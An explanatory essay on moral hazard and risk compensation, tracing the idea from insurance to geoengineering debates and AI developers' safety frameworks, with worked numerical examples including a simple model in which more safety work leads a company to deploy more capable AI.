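# Moral hazard in transformative technologies: when development weakens the efforts to contain its risks

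## What does moral hazard mean, and when does a technology create it?

Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. The idea comes from insurance. A shopkeeper insured against theft may leave the door unlocked while in the back office, since the insurer will pay for whatever is stolen. Economists later extended the term to bank bailouts, disaster relief and welfare, and writers on climate policy have applied it to technologies since about 2000.

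The worry is mostly about transformative technologies, which can change society on a very large scale, for good or ill. Climate engineering, or geoengineering, is the case with the longest literature. It includes solar geoengineering (reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth) and carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it). Many people fear that the prospect of either would weaken mitigation. In general, mitigation is effort to prevent or reduce a harm; in climate policy, it means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions at source. Artificial intelligence raises a different fear, that companies will spend too little on preventing disasters that would mainly harm other people. Both fears are called "moral hazard", although their mechanisms differ.

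### The insurance problem

*Hazard* is an Old French word for games of chance that passed into early probability theory in the seventeenth century, according to *The morals of moral hazard*. The "moral" part reflects the difficulty insurers had in judging the strangers who bought their policies. Pearson (2011), in *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth-and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes the imperfect methods that British life and fire offices of the period used to assess the customer as well as the building. A "moral hazard" could be a person of bad character, whom the company ought to turn away, or, as the legal scholar Albert Lin (2013) explains in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, the temptation that a badly drawn contract created for a decent person. Some insurers meant arson and others meant carelessness. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues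 (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a commentator who complained in 1885 that the term involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception".

Economists refined the concept. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow treated moral hazard as a practical limit on insurance, though the article otherwise argued strongly for more of it. Ideally, an insurance policy covers events outside the customer's control, but in practice the customer always has some influence. Fires are largely a matter of luck, but carelessness makes them more likely. A patient's bill depends on the illness, but also on the patient's choice of doctor and how freely that doctor prescribes. None of this requires bad character. An insured person who skips a precaution is responding to what it costs and what it saves, which is why the economist Mark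 Pauly could describe moral hazard as morally neutral in 1968.

Suppose a warehouse owner would lose 1,000,000 in a fire. Taking care, for example by hiring a night watchman, costs 10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of fire from 3% to 1%. Without insurance, the owner would lose an average of 30,000 a year by taking no care, but only 20,000 by hiring the watchman (10,000 in fire losses and 10,000 in wages), so the owner hires him.

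Now the owner buys full cover, at a premium that is the same with or without a watchman. The watchman still costs 10,000 but no longer saves the owner anything, so the owner lets him go and the chance of fire returns to 3%. An insurer that charged 10,000, expecting a careful customer, pays out 30,000 in an average year. An insurer that foresees this charges 30,000, and the owner is worse off, because full cover plus a watchman would have cost only 20,000 if the insurer could have checked on the watchman and insisted on him. Either way, the owner and insurer together lose 10,000 a year more than they would have with the watchman.

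Partial cover brings the watchman back. Let *s* be the share of the loss that stays with the owner. Care then saves the owner

(3% − 1%) × *s* × 1,000,000 = 20,000 × *s*

and costs 10,000, so it pays only when *s* is more than one half. An owner who bears 60% of the loss compares 18,000 a year without care to 16,000 with it, and keeps the watchman. An owner who bears 40% compares 12,000 to 14,000 and does not. (The sums leave out the owner's dislike of risk, which would move the threshold somewhat.) Insurers call this coinsurance, and Arrow noted that many medical policies already had it. The remedy has an obvious price. People buy insurance to be rid of a ruinous loss, and here the owner has to keep more than half of it.

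Insurers can also monitor their customers or base premiums on their records. Arrow observed that in medicine, the doctor who certifies that a treatment is necessary acts as a check for the insurer, though a far from perfect one. Pricing by record seems to work better. Lin cites studies of workers' compensation in which higher benefits were associated with longer claims and more reported accidents, but not necessarily with more injuries. Researchers attribute the injury finding to premiums that rise for employers with poor safety records.

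A drop in precaution is a loss to society only if the precaution was worth more than it cost. If the watchman cost 25,000 a year, an uninsured owner would not hire one, and an insured owner who also went without one would waste nothing. Nor does insurance always reduce precaution. Lin lists three assumptions behind the prediction that it will: people respond rationally to incentives, they control how much care they take, and money makes up for the loss. Where one of these fails, the effect should be smaller. Some studies of car insurance, for instance, find only a weak effect, and the usual explanation is that no payment fully compensates a driver for an injury.

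### Four effects under one name

A technology can change the owner's incentives even when no insurer is involved, and it can do so in several ways that people often treat as the same.

Moral hazard in the strict sense requires a loss that someone else bears. If a dam above a town fails, the company that runs it loses the dam, but the townspeople lose their homes, so the company has too little reason to pay for inspections. In terms of the warehouse example, *s* is small from the start. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The law can enlarge an externality, as limited liability does by capping what a company's owners can lose.

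Risk compensation means using a thing more dangerously because it has become safer. Seat belts are the standard example: a belted driver has less to fear from a crash and may drive less carefully. This can happen whenever the chance or severity of a loss falls, even if nobody passes the loss to anyone else. Suppose the uninsured warehouse owner installs sprinklers that prevent seven fires in ten. The yearly chance of fire becomes 0.9% without a watchman and 0.3% with one. The watchman now saves 6,000 a year but still costs 10,000, so the owner dismisses him. The yearly chance of fire is then 0.9%, barely lower than the 1% before the sprinklers. The owner has made no mistake, because the yearly bill for fire and care has dropped from 20,000 to 9,000, before the price of the sprinklers. The owner has given up most of the possible gain in safety to save money. The same reasoning would not excuse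 the driver, whose less careful driving also endangers pedestrians.

Crowding out occurs when one party's protective effort leads another party to make less. Wagner and Merk recall in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* that Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia met this objection, because citizens who could count on the brigade might stop guarding against fire. If a town buys a fire engine that would limit the damage at the warehouse to 400,000, the watchman saves the owner 8,000 a year. That is less than the watchman's wage, so the owner stops paying for one and the town's spending replaces the owner's. The town may still be much better off, depending on what the engine costs and how many other buildings it saves.

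Mitigation deterrence, the broadest of the four, means that mitigation is reduced or delayed because someone introduces, or merely considers, another way of handling the risk. Jebari and colleagues trace this use to the social scientists Nils Markusson, Duncan McLaren and David Tyfield, whose 2018 definition covers deterrence "for any reason". Individuals may change their habits, a new option may alter which policies look reasonable, or an industry may use it to argue for delay. The technology need not exist yet. A government that plans to use carbon removal can in theory meet a distant climate target while cutting emissions less today. If the removal then falls short, the plans may have served as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, as SRM360's 2024 explainer *Mitigation Displacement* points out. Much of this literature concerns the technical fix, a technology meant to remove or mask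 a harm without changing the behaviour that causes it.

Real cases often mix these effects. Lin cites research on New Orleans, where federal levees and federal flood insurance together encouraged building on low, flood-prone ground. The levees made floods less likely, which can lead to risk compensation. The insurance moved part of the remaining loss to other people, which is moral hazard in the strict sense. Changing the outcome requires knowing how much each contributed, because higher premiums for risky houses would address the insurance but do little about a false sense of safety behind the levee.

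### The quarrel over the name in climate policy

Wagner and Merk credit the physicist David Keith (2000) with bringing the term into the debate on geoengineering. In the review *Geoengineering the Climate*, Keith asked whether merely knowing of a demonstrably cheap, low-risk method would weaken the political will to deal with climate change. Others had described geoengineering as a kind of insurance. Keith reasoned that collective insurance encourages behaviour that suits the individual but not society, and that geoengineering would pose a similar hazard if it encouraged too little investment in mitigation. For example, if cheap biological stores of carbon, such as forests, led governments to postpone emission cuts and later leaked, their existence would have done harm.

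Keith's other example is more surprising because the technology in it is a good idea. He imagines that, some decades from now, a binding agreement limits the peak concentration of carbon dioxide to 600 parts per million and requires a later fall to below 450. Cutting emissions then turns out to cost more than expected, and the climate turns out to be more sensitive. The coalition behind the agreement is just strong enough to keep the targets, but too weak to tighten them. Someone proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage during the peak years. The sunshade might be society's best choice, but it would still present a moral hazard if it encouraged governments to retreat from their agreed cuts. Showing that a technology creates a moral hazard therefore does not settle whether to use it.

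Keith reported that policy analysts were arguing over whether public reports on climate change should mention geoengineering, for fear that politicians would take it too seriously. Wagner and Merk think this fear may have been the main reason for a long taboo on studying solar geoengineering. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay in 2006.

Several specialists now reject the term "moral hazard". The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds (2014), replying to a reader, accepted that the term comes from insurance economics but called it "a weak model" for the worry about climate engineering. In *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, Reynolds (2015) prefers to treat climate engineering and mitigation as substitutes. When a new substitute for a good appears, people may rationally buy less of the old one and be better off. They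 may even buy more of both, if the new option leaves them rich enough. In a later chapter, *Solar Geoengineering and Emissions Abatement*, Reynolds (2019) called both moral hazard and risk compensation "imperfect analogies".

Wagner and Merk call "moral hazard" a misnomer when applied to solar geoengineering. Economists use the term for incentives between two parties, such as an insurer and a customer. A society that talks about solar geoengineering and then cuts emissions less is more like a patient who starts taking statins and exercises a little less. Since no insurer is being cheated, "crowding out" would be a better description. They also object to the word "moral" because it makes any trade-off between the two policies look like a failing of character. They do not doubt that the effect exists, and they expect fossil-fuel interests to exploit it.

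Lin sees the same weakness but keeps the term. If geoengineering is an insurance policy, the insurer is the government that sponsors it and the insured are the voters and politicians who might then do less to cut emissions, so the two groups are largely the same people. Lin still places geoengineering in a wider category called reactive risk, in which the probability of an event changes once somebody decides what to do about it. Lin uses "geoengineering moral hazard" only as shorthand for changes in behaviour that create additional risk.

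The critics are mostly right that the strict term does not fit solar geoengineering. Emissions were already an externality before anyone thought of cooling the planet, because much of the damage falls on other countries and later generations. Solar geoengineering chiefly changes how bad that damage looks, which is closer to risk compensation. But the strict term does fit the burden a programme would pass on. Lin notes that a programme might have to run for several hundred years, because stopping it would let temperatures rebound abruptly. A generation that emitted more because it had started spraying particles into the stratosphere would leave its successors both the job of spraying and the danger of an interruption.

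Jebari and colleagues want to replace the whole framework with "risk-response feedback". They would assess how a complete package of policies would change the climate, both directly and through people's reactions to it. A sea wall might make a coastal city's residents more relaxed about emissions, or it might make climate change more vivid and have the opposite effect, and further policies could push the balance either way. Jebari and colleagues argue that talk of moral hazard presents mitigation and geoengineering as rivals when the world will need a combination of measures, and that such talk may itself encourage people to trade one for the other. Their advice to judge packages is sensible, but they overstate the contrast with insurance. They write that policymakers, unlike insurers, have more than one kind of intervention at their disposal, yet Arrow's insurers had coinsurance, inspection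 and control over payments. Their claim that the phrase itself does damage is a conjecture, for which they offer no measurements.

Some writers use other names. SRM360 prefers "mitigation displacement", saying that "deterrence" suggests a threat. Tsipiras and Grant (2022), in *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard*, found that writers on geoengineering use "moral hazard" ambiguously.

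The choice of word matters mainly because it affects who has to prove what. Lin argues that moral hazard turns up in so many settings, from health insurance to banking, that people should presume it for geoengineering too. Reynolds considers the general evidence inconclusive and argues that those who would restrict research should have to show that the effect is likely, that it would do harm, and that people and the environment would be safer without the option. Lin's presumption seems reasonable for a person who holds an insurance policy and controls the precaution. It is much weaker for electorates and governments reacting to a technology that nobody has deployed, where Lin's three assumptions are hard to check.

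### Protective technologies and dangerous ones

The difference between two kinds of technology matters more than the dispute over terminology. Some technologies protect against an existing danger, and the worry is that they weaken other efforts against it. Solar geoengineering, sea walls and seat belts are examples. Other technologies are themselves the source of danger, and the worry is that developing them weakens efforts to contain their risks.

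A protective technology is like sprinklers in a warehouse that already exists and could already burn. A dangerous technology is more like a new warehouse full of fireworks, built next to other people's houses. Its owner will take some care, but only as much as the owner's own stock justifies, and will lose sales for every week that inspections take.

Advanced AI largely resembles the fireworks example. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide how much to spend on safety work, which makes a system less likely to cause disaster at a given level of capability. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the measured or expected dangers of their models. If a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, a developer has the same incentives as the dam operator, and competition and the pursuit of revenue can discourage caution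 further.

The technology's effects are compared with the counterfactual trajectory, the path the world would have taken if nobody had developed or proposed it. For a protective technology, that path still includes the danger and whatever people would have done about it. Without solar geoengineering, for example, the warming remains. A sea wall may therefore save lives even if it makes people somewhat careless. For a dangerous technology, the path includes less of the danger, or none, but also none of the technology's benefits. A company developing such a technology may therefore leave the world at greater risk than if it had built nothing, even if it spends heavily on safety.

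Some technologies protect against one risk and create another. Solar geoengineering would protect against warming, but it might also disturb the Asian and African monsoons, which billions of people depend on for food. Keith pointed out that one country or a few could deploy it alone. Such a country might cut its emissions too little because it had the technology, and might also take too little care to avoid disrupting rainfall elsewhere.

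## How do we tell whether a technology has left the world worse protected?

Critics who call geoengineering a moral hazard have several different complaints. Benjamin Hale, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, set out fifteen versions of the argument in a workshop talk, *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010). For each one, Hale named the "hazarded wrong", the bad thing that the technology might encourage, and raised an objection. Hale returned to the subject in a book chapter, *The World that Would Have Been* (2012).

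Like the economist Mark Pauly, Hale sees nothing inherently wrong with people taking more risks because they are insured. In an earlier paper, *Moral Hazards* (2005), Hale considered whether such behaviour is wrong because it involves deception, cheating or stealing, and rejected all three explanations. Critics who call geoengineering bad because it is a moral hazard still have to explain what is bad about the behaviour it would encourage.

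Hale gives the example of a world in which every car and factory has a scrubber that cleans its exhaust. Hale thinks it would still matter how much fuel people burned, but for reasons other than risk, harm or cost. People who agree may have a good objection to burning so much fuel, but it isn't about safety, and they would hold it even if the scrubbers worked perfectly.

### Business as usual, perverse behaviour and the world that might have been

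According to the business-as-usual argument, geoengineering would let people go on burning fossil fuels without changing how they live. Hale replies that people who go on as before do not increase their exposure to risk, so the case does not meet the definition of moral hazard. Besides, letting people go on as before is the point of geoengineering.

The reply about definitions works only if people would have gone on as before without the technology. If they were about to halve their emissions and the prospect of a sunshade stopped them, they face more risk than they otherwise would, even though their behaviour has not changed. Lean (2024) counts such cases as moral hazard in *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*, which concerns engineered organisms that could clean up pollution. On Lean's account, polluters can exploit a new technology either by doing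 more damage or by abandoning reductions they would otherwise have made.

According to the perverse behaviours argument, people will do worse than business as usual, for example by consuming more. Hale compares this to worries about helmets, seat belts and birth control, and objects that if geoengineering removes the harm, the extra consumption is no longer harmful, so the critic has to show what is perverse about it. The objection would be strong if geoengineering removed all the harm, but the real proposals would not. Particles in the stratosphere would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans, as Baum (2014) points out in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, so burning more fossil fuel would still do damage.

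The counterfactual world argument is that the technology sets the world on a worse path than another it could have taken. Hale objects that whether the new path is worse depends on the facts, and that nobody can avoid the problem because every choice of technology has an opportunity cost. A government that spends money on solar farms cannot spend the same money on nuclear plants, and perhaps the nuclear path would have been better.

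Neither objection defeats the argument. If a claim depends on the facts, that is a reason to look for them. The point about opportunity costs does rule out comparing the technology to the best world imaginable, but a critic can still make the argument by describing the path the world would probably have taken otherwise and showing that it was safer.

Most of Hale's other arguments need a different kind of support. The complaint that geoengineering lets some countries free-ride on others requires an account of fair shares, and the complaint about hubris requires a view of humanity's proper place in nature. Lean calls objections like the one about hubris "intrinsic", and warns scientists that proving a technology works will not persuade someone who thinks using it is wrong in itself. Hale is such an opponent, and has argued elsewhere that geoengineering is a kind of "moral trespass". In the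 talk, Hale complains that people who rely on the words "moral hazard" tend to assume that everyone else already sees what is wrong.

### A test with invented numbers

If the wrong in question is simply harm, the counterfactual world argument comes down to arithmetic. The following test is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study. Let

- *H0* be the expected harm without the technology,
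- *H1* the expected harm after mitigation slips but before the fix acts,
- *q* the chance that the fix works,
- *f* the share of the harm that it removes if it works, and
- *S* its side harms, which for simplicity arise whether it works or not.

If the fix works, it leaves a harm of (1 − *f*)*H1*. If it fails, the whole of *H1* remains. Weighting the two by their chances gives

*q*(1 − *f*)*H1* + (1 − *q*)*H1* = (1 − *qf*)*H1*,

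so the technology leaves the world worse off in expectation if

(1 − *qf*)*H1* + *S* > *H0*.

If *H0* = 100, *q* = 0.5, *f* = 0.6 and *S* = 5, the left side is 0.7 × *H1* + 5, which reaches 100 when *H1* is about 136. Weaker mitigation could therefore raise the underlying harm by a third, and the world would still be slightly better off on average.

| Harm after slippage (*H1*) | Total if the fix works | Total if it fails | Average |
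|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no slippage) | 45 | 105 | 75 |
| 120 | 53 | 125 | 89 |
| 140 | 61 | 145 | 103 |

Lean thinks that moral hazard objections often give too much weight to the bad behaviour, because people find it offensive, and too little to the good that the technology does. In the middle row, for example, people have become more careless, but the expected harm has still fallen from 100 to 89.

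But the average doesn't show how much harm occurs when the fix fails. In that case, the harm is *H1* + *S*, which is more than *H0* if there has been any slippage. With *H1* at 120, the technology lowers the expected harm by 11 but has an even chance of leaving the world 25 worse off than if nobody had thought of it. Someone who wants the lowest average harm should accept that gamble, but someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should refuse it.

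It is reasonable to give the worst case extra weight when a decision cannot be undone. McLaren's *Quantifying the Potential Scale of Mitigation Deterrence from Greenhouse Gas Removal Techniques* focuses on a "plausible worst case" because a government that counts on future carbon removal cannot go back and make the cuts it skipped. The paper leaves out possible benefits, such as the chance that the hope of balancing the carbon budget will spur people to cut emissions. Its estimates of the emissions at stake therefore show how bad the outcome could be, and should not be used in the test as the expected value of *H1*.

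Baum goes further. A graph in the paper shows three temperature paths: a steady rise without geoengineering, a flat line with it, and one that stays flat until about 2080 and then shoots up because a war or pandemic has stopped the injections. Survivors of the war or pandemic would then face very rapid warming as well. Baum suggests that if civilisation could endure ordinary warming but not this "double catastrophe", it may be best to abstain from geoengineering, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely a halt to the injections.

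That conclusion is too strong. Baum describes ways in which ordinary warming might also end civilisation. If it could, both paths carry the same kind of risk, and the probabilities matter again. Baum also cites estimates that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening in any year, and infers that it is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. But over three centuries, those rates imply a chance of about 26% to 95%.

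Much also depends on what people believe about the fix. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, stresses the difference between how well solar geoengineering could replace emission cuts and how well people think it could. Suppose people put *q* at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, and let *H1* rise until the harm they expect is back at 100. *H1* will then be about 207, and the true expected harm about 150, which is 50% higher than if nobody had offered them the fix.

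Early versions of a technology are especially risky for this reason. Lean notes that they are usually inefficient, but polluters may respond as soon as they hear of them. Lean advises scientists to delay release where they expect polluters to take advantage. If an early version removed only a fifth of the harm and the other numbers stayed the same, break-even would fall from 136 to about 106.

The test measures only protection, not the money people save by doing less mitigation. In the bottom row of the table, the world is worse protected by 3, but if the slippage saved the equivalent of 10, the world would be better off overall. In climate policy, the net gain from doing less mitigation is probably small or negative, because where governments already do too little, the emissions cuts they skip would mostly have been worth more than they cost.

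### Which world to compare with

The hardest number to choose is *H0*. *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, a 2014 paper, uses a "baseline portfolio", the set of climate policies governments would choose if research into climate engineering went no further. An effective technology might justify some reduction in mitigation, and the paper counts the reduction as bad only if the new set of policies is worse than the baseline. This standard is sensible, but many people in the debate use a different one without saying so.

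Suppose that harm would fall to 40 if governments cut emissions as fast as they should. The technology in the middle row of the table, with a harm of 89, looks terrible compared with that ideal, but good compared with the harm of 100 that would result from what governments are likely to do without it.

The comparison with the ideal is misleading because it changes how governments behave as well as whether the technology exists. Governments behave well in the world without the technology and badly in the world with it. *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, by the philosopher Clark, identifies this inconsistency in a 2022 letter in which more than 60 scientists and other academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The signatories thought that the current world order was unfit to control the technology fairly, but also that the world could decarbonise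 if it took the right steps. Clark asks why governments capable of decarbonising so rapidly could not be trusted with solar geoengineering.

Supporters of research often make the opposite mistake. They argue that the world needs the technology because governments will cut emissions too slowly, but then assume that having it will not slow the cuts further. In the example, they would compare 100 to 75 and report a gain of 25, when the gain after slippage is 11.

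If governments behave ideally in both worlds, the harm is 40 without the technology and 0.7 × 40 + 5 = 33 with it. The technology still helps a little, though it would do net harm if *S* were more than 12. Writers disagree about whether geoengineering would help or do harm under ideal behavior. Clark cites an op-ed in which David Keith argued for research even in a world that eliminates all emissions by 2050, because the warming up to that point would keep hurting people. Morrow and Svoboda, in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, say that the strongest arguments for geoengineering start from the concession that an ideally just world should not use it, and rely on the fact that our world is not ideally just.

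Clark's remedy is to assume throughout that powerful people and organisations will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests. Both options are then unattractive. If scientists give up solar geoengineering research, fossil-fuel companies still slow the energy transition, temperatures rise well past 1.5 degrees, and nothing can relieve the damage quickly. If the research continues, the same companies use it to slow the transition further, and rich countries set the "global thermostat" to suit themselves, but later governments may at least be able to limit some of the harm. Clark does not choose between the two, but someone can accept that the technology would weaken mitigation and still favour the research.

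Likely behaviour is the right baseline for judging a technology as a whole. A developer deciding whether to build it faces a different question, because somebody else may build it anyway. Suppose a careless rival would produce the same technology with side harms of 20 instead of 5. The expected harm with the rival's version would be 0.7 × 120 + 20 = 104.

| What would happen otherwise | Harm otherwise | Harm if a careful developer builds it | Verdict |
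|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it, and governments cut emissions as they should | 40 | 89 | Worse by 49 |
| Nobody builds it, and governments cut emissions as they probably will | 100 | 89 | Better by 11 |
| A careless rival builds it | 104 | 89 | Better by 15 |

The bottom row makes the careful developer look better than it should, because it assumes that the rival then stays out. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the world still suffers the rival's side harms and the careful developer has prevented nothing.

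This baseline has become important in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed in its safety framework to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3, published in February 2026, shifted the focus to the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic reasoned that if one company paused to add safeguards and the others carried on without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe", in which the least careful companies set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

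The argument may be right about any one company, but it treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed. Clark argues that the head of a fossil-fuel company cannot justify a decision by assuming that heads of fossil-fuel companies will behave badly, because that person's own conduct helps make the assumption true. An AI developer is in the same position, since each of its competitors sees it as one of the "others" who will build the technology anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the new policy will have helped create the situation it was meant to prepare for.

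Companies also use the "somebody else" baseline to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They look at its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of tools people can already get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this approach for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model that only does what cheap, available tools already do adds little risk. But the framework warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, and it recommends that developers test again after any material change to a model, such as new training data or tools.

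*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for including marginal risk as a factor in its assessments, because its judgment then depends on how much risk other companies were willing to take. If companies relied on marginal risk alone, the added risks would accumulate. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each adding 2 units of expected harm to what is already available, and each company has a rule against adding more than 3. Every release follows the rule, but together they add 10 units.

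For the most dangerous technologies, the answer can depend on how much risk humanity would face without them. Baum imagines an advanced AI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone but would, if it succeeded, remove all other threats of extinction. If those threats have a 60% chance of wiping out humanity, launching the AI lowers the total risk to 50%. If they have only a 10% chance, launching it raises the risk to 50%. Baum concludes that reducing poverty and greenhouse-gas emissions could lower the risk from AI, because people who are not desperate have less reason to gamble on it.

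The choice between 50% and 60% leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that a ten-year delay carries a 5% chance of extinction from other causes, but gives researchers time to cut the AI's risk to 30%. The total risk is then about 34%, which is lower than if the AI were launched now or never. Hale's remark about opportunity costs is most useful here. Building a technology can be better than never building it, but worse than building it later or more carefully.

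### Evidence about a path nobody took

Even a well-chosen baseline describes something that did not happen. Lean points out that the researcher has to compare what people did after a technology appeared with what they would have done if nobody had known of it. McLaren notes that mitigation deterrence is still hard to detect in practice.

Moral hazard is easier to study in insurance, where researchers can compare many drivers, places and years under different rules, than in carbon removal, where there is only one atmosphere and no comparison group of governments unaware of the technology. Even in insurance, results vary. Lean cites a study in which traffic deaths rose by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured motorists, and another that found no link between seat-belt laws and riskier driving. Lean concludes that moral hazard depends on local conditions and that nobody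 should assume it in advance.

Historical cases are one substitute. Lean's main example is "clean coal", the promise that power stations would capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground. Governments in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia used the idea to justify keeping inefficient coal plants or building new ones. At Hazelwood in Australia, the least efficient power station in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the technology could capture 0.05% of the emissions.

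The case shows that governments used the promise of a technical fix as an excuse, but not how much the excuse affected what they did. Hazelwood might have closed sooner without it, or a government determined to burn coal might have found another excuse. To tell which is true, a historian would need evidence from before the promise, such as a closure plan that the government then dropped.

Researchers usually use surveys to study a technology that does not exist yet. They can tell some people about it, leave others uninformed, and compare the two groups' support for cutting emissions. But people who mean to exploit a technology have a reason to hide that intention, and institutions make the most important decisions. Lean cites a finding that 100 companies account for 71% of global emissions since 1988. Even an accurate survey of households could miss how those companies will respond.

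Aldy and McLaren (2021), in *Solar Climate Intervention*, separately answered an essay that had called research the best defence against moral hazard. McLaren, whose reply appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that the essay focused on individuals and neglected political effects and effects that emerge from the system as a whole. Aldy, an economist, questioned whether mitigation would fall at all. That prediction depends on governments having already worked out the best amount of mitigation and adjusting it when a new option appears, and their record gives little sign of that. Serious talk of blocking sunlight might instead be an "awful action alert" that frightens people into cutting emissions. That is possible, but a government that has not worked out the best amount of mitigation can still use a new option as a reason to do less.

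Computer models can produce both paths. Grant (2021) used an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, the energy system and the climate, to study the trade-off between emission cuts and carbon removal. A modeller can run such a model with and without removal and keep everything else the same. McLaren finds that late removal tends to replace early cuts in these models because they typically look for the cheapest way to meet a target. The weakness is that the results show what a cost-minimising planner would do, whereas real governments may cut less and then find that the removal never arrives.

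Models of this kind also leave out what happens when many people respond to the same promise. McLaren gives the example of volunteers who plant trees to capture 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers may then feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, and so may the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees. Each would be acting reasonably if considered alone, but if all four do so, they emit 400 tonnes while the trees capture 100. An analyst who compared the trees with only one of the four would conclude that the scheme caused no net emissions.

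Other people's responses can also change what a careful person ought to do. In an example of Clark's, ten people need a dam to hold back a flood, and five of them will not help. If the five sit and drink coffee, the others should work harder and finish the dam. If the five will steal materials at night and break down what the others have built, it may be better for everyone to abandon the dam and prepare for the flood alone. Half the group fails to cooperate in both cases, so we need to know what uncooperative governments or companies will do as well as how many there will be.

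Because *H1* depends on these responses, policy can change it. This makes it useful to judge whole packages of measures, as Jebari and colleagues advise. A sunshade with binding emission cuts attached could pass the test even if the same sunshade alone would fail. Lean proposes that scientists and funders secure public commitments to reduce pollution, and set up monitoring, before they release a technology. Such commitments would also leave a dated record of what polluters had intended to do. That record would be only a rough guide to what they would have done without the technology, because governments often miss their targets anyway.

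## Can making a technology safer raise the risk of disaster?

Making a technology safer can raise the risk of disaster even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the sprinklers in the earlier warehouse example prevent only six fires in ten instead of seven. The watchman would then save the owner 8,000 a year but cost 10,000, so the owner still dismisses him. The yearly chance of fire rises to 1.2%, from 1% with a watchman and no sprinklers, but the owner's expected yearly cost of fires and precautions falls to 12,000.

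Risk compensation is partial if riskier behaviour cancels some of a safety gain, and full if it cancels all of it. In this warehouse it is more than full, because the accident has become more likely. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) uses a simple model of an AI company to show that rational behaviour can cancel all of a safety gain or more. He observes that many people expect it to cancel only part of the gain at worst.

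### A developer decides how far to go

In the model, a single company deploys an AI system that either immediately causes an existential catastrophe, such as one that kills everyone, or turns out to be safe. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The company then chooses *C*, which is how capable the system is and how widely the company deploys it. The company does no safety work of its own, so the outsiders' work can't crowd any out, and any loss of safety must come from a more dangerous choice of *C*.

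The chance of survival is

*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*).

The function exp(−*x*) equals 1 when *x* is 0, is about 0.37 when *x* is 1, and shrinks towards 0 as *x* grows. Survival is therefore certain at *C* = 0, which Trammell defines as the highest level of capability that carries no risk. Beyond that point, more capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes any given level of capability safer.

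If the catastrophe does not happen, the company's payoff is *C* + *k*. Here *k* is the value that the company puts on life without the technology, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as 0. One unit of capability is by definition whatever adds one unit to the payoff. The company's expected payoff is

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

and its derivative with respect to *C* is

exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*].

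The derivative is positive as long as *C* + *k* is less than *S*, so the company adds capability until the two are equal:

*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is no greater than *k*, even the first step is not worth the danger and the company stays at *C* = 0. Otherwise, putting its choice back into the formula for survival gives

*P* = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)),

which falls as *S* rises whenever *k* is positive.

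Let *k* be 1. With *S* = 1, the company chooses *C* = 0 and everyone survives. With *S* = 2, it chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. With *S* = 4, it chooses *C* = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. If the company had left capability at 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, the chance would have risen to 78%. It tripled capability because, under the rule, *C* + *k* must also double from 2 to 4, and since *k* stays at 1, the whole increase comes from *C*.

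The result depends on *k*. If the company thinks that life without AI is no better than the catastrophe (*k* = 0), capability rises in proportion to safety work, so the chance of survival stays at 37%. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning the company thinks that life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical, which is surely right.

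Safety work lets a company develop more capability at the same level of risk. A company that insists on a 90% chance of survival can choose a *C* of 0.21 when *S* is 2, and 0.42 when *S* is 4. Trammell compares the company to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. When carrots become cheaper, the shopper may spend some of the savings on potatoes, or may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. A company with a positive *k* is like the second shopper, and chooses more capability and a lower chance of survival. In this model, a government that funds safety work for such a company should therefore expect the chance of survival to fall.

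### Why flying became safer anyway

The company in the model always has something to gain from more capability, but real technologies usually reach a point where going further would bring little benefit even if it were perfectly safe. The simplest way to include this limit is to cap *C*. The table uses *k* = 1 and a cap of 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Company's expected payoff |
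|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 3 | 61% | 2.43 |
| 10 | 3 | 74% | 2.96 |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 3.62 |

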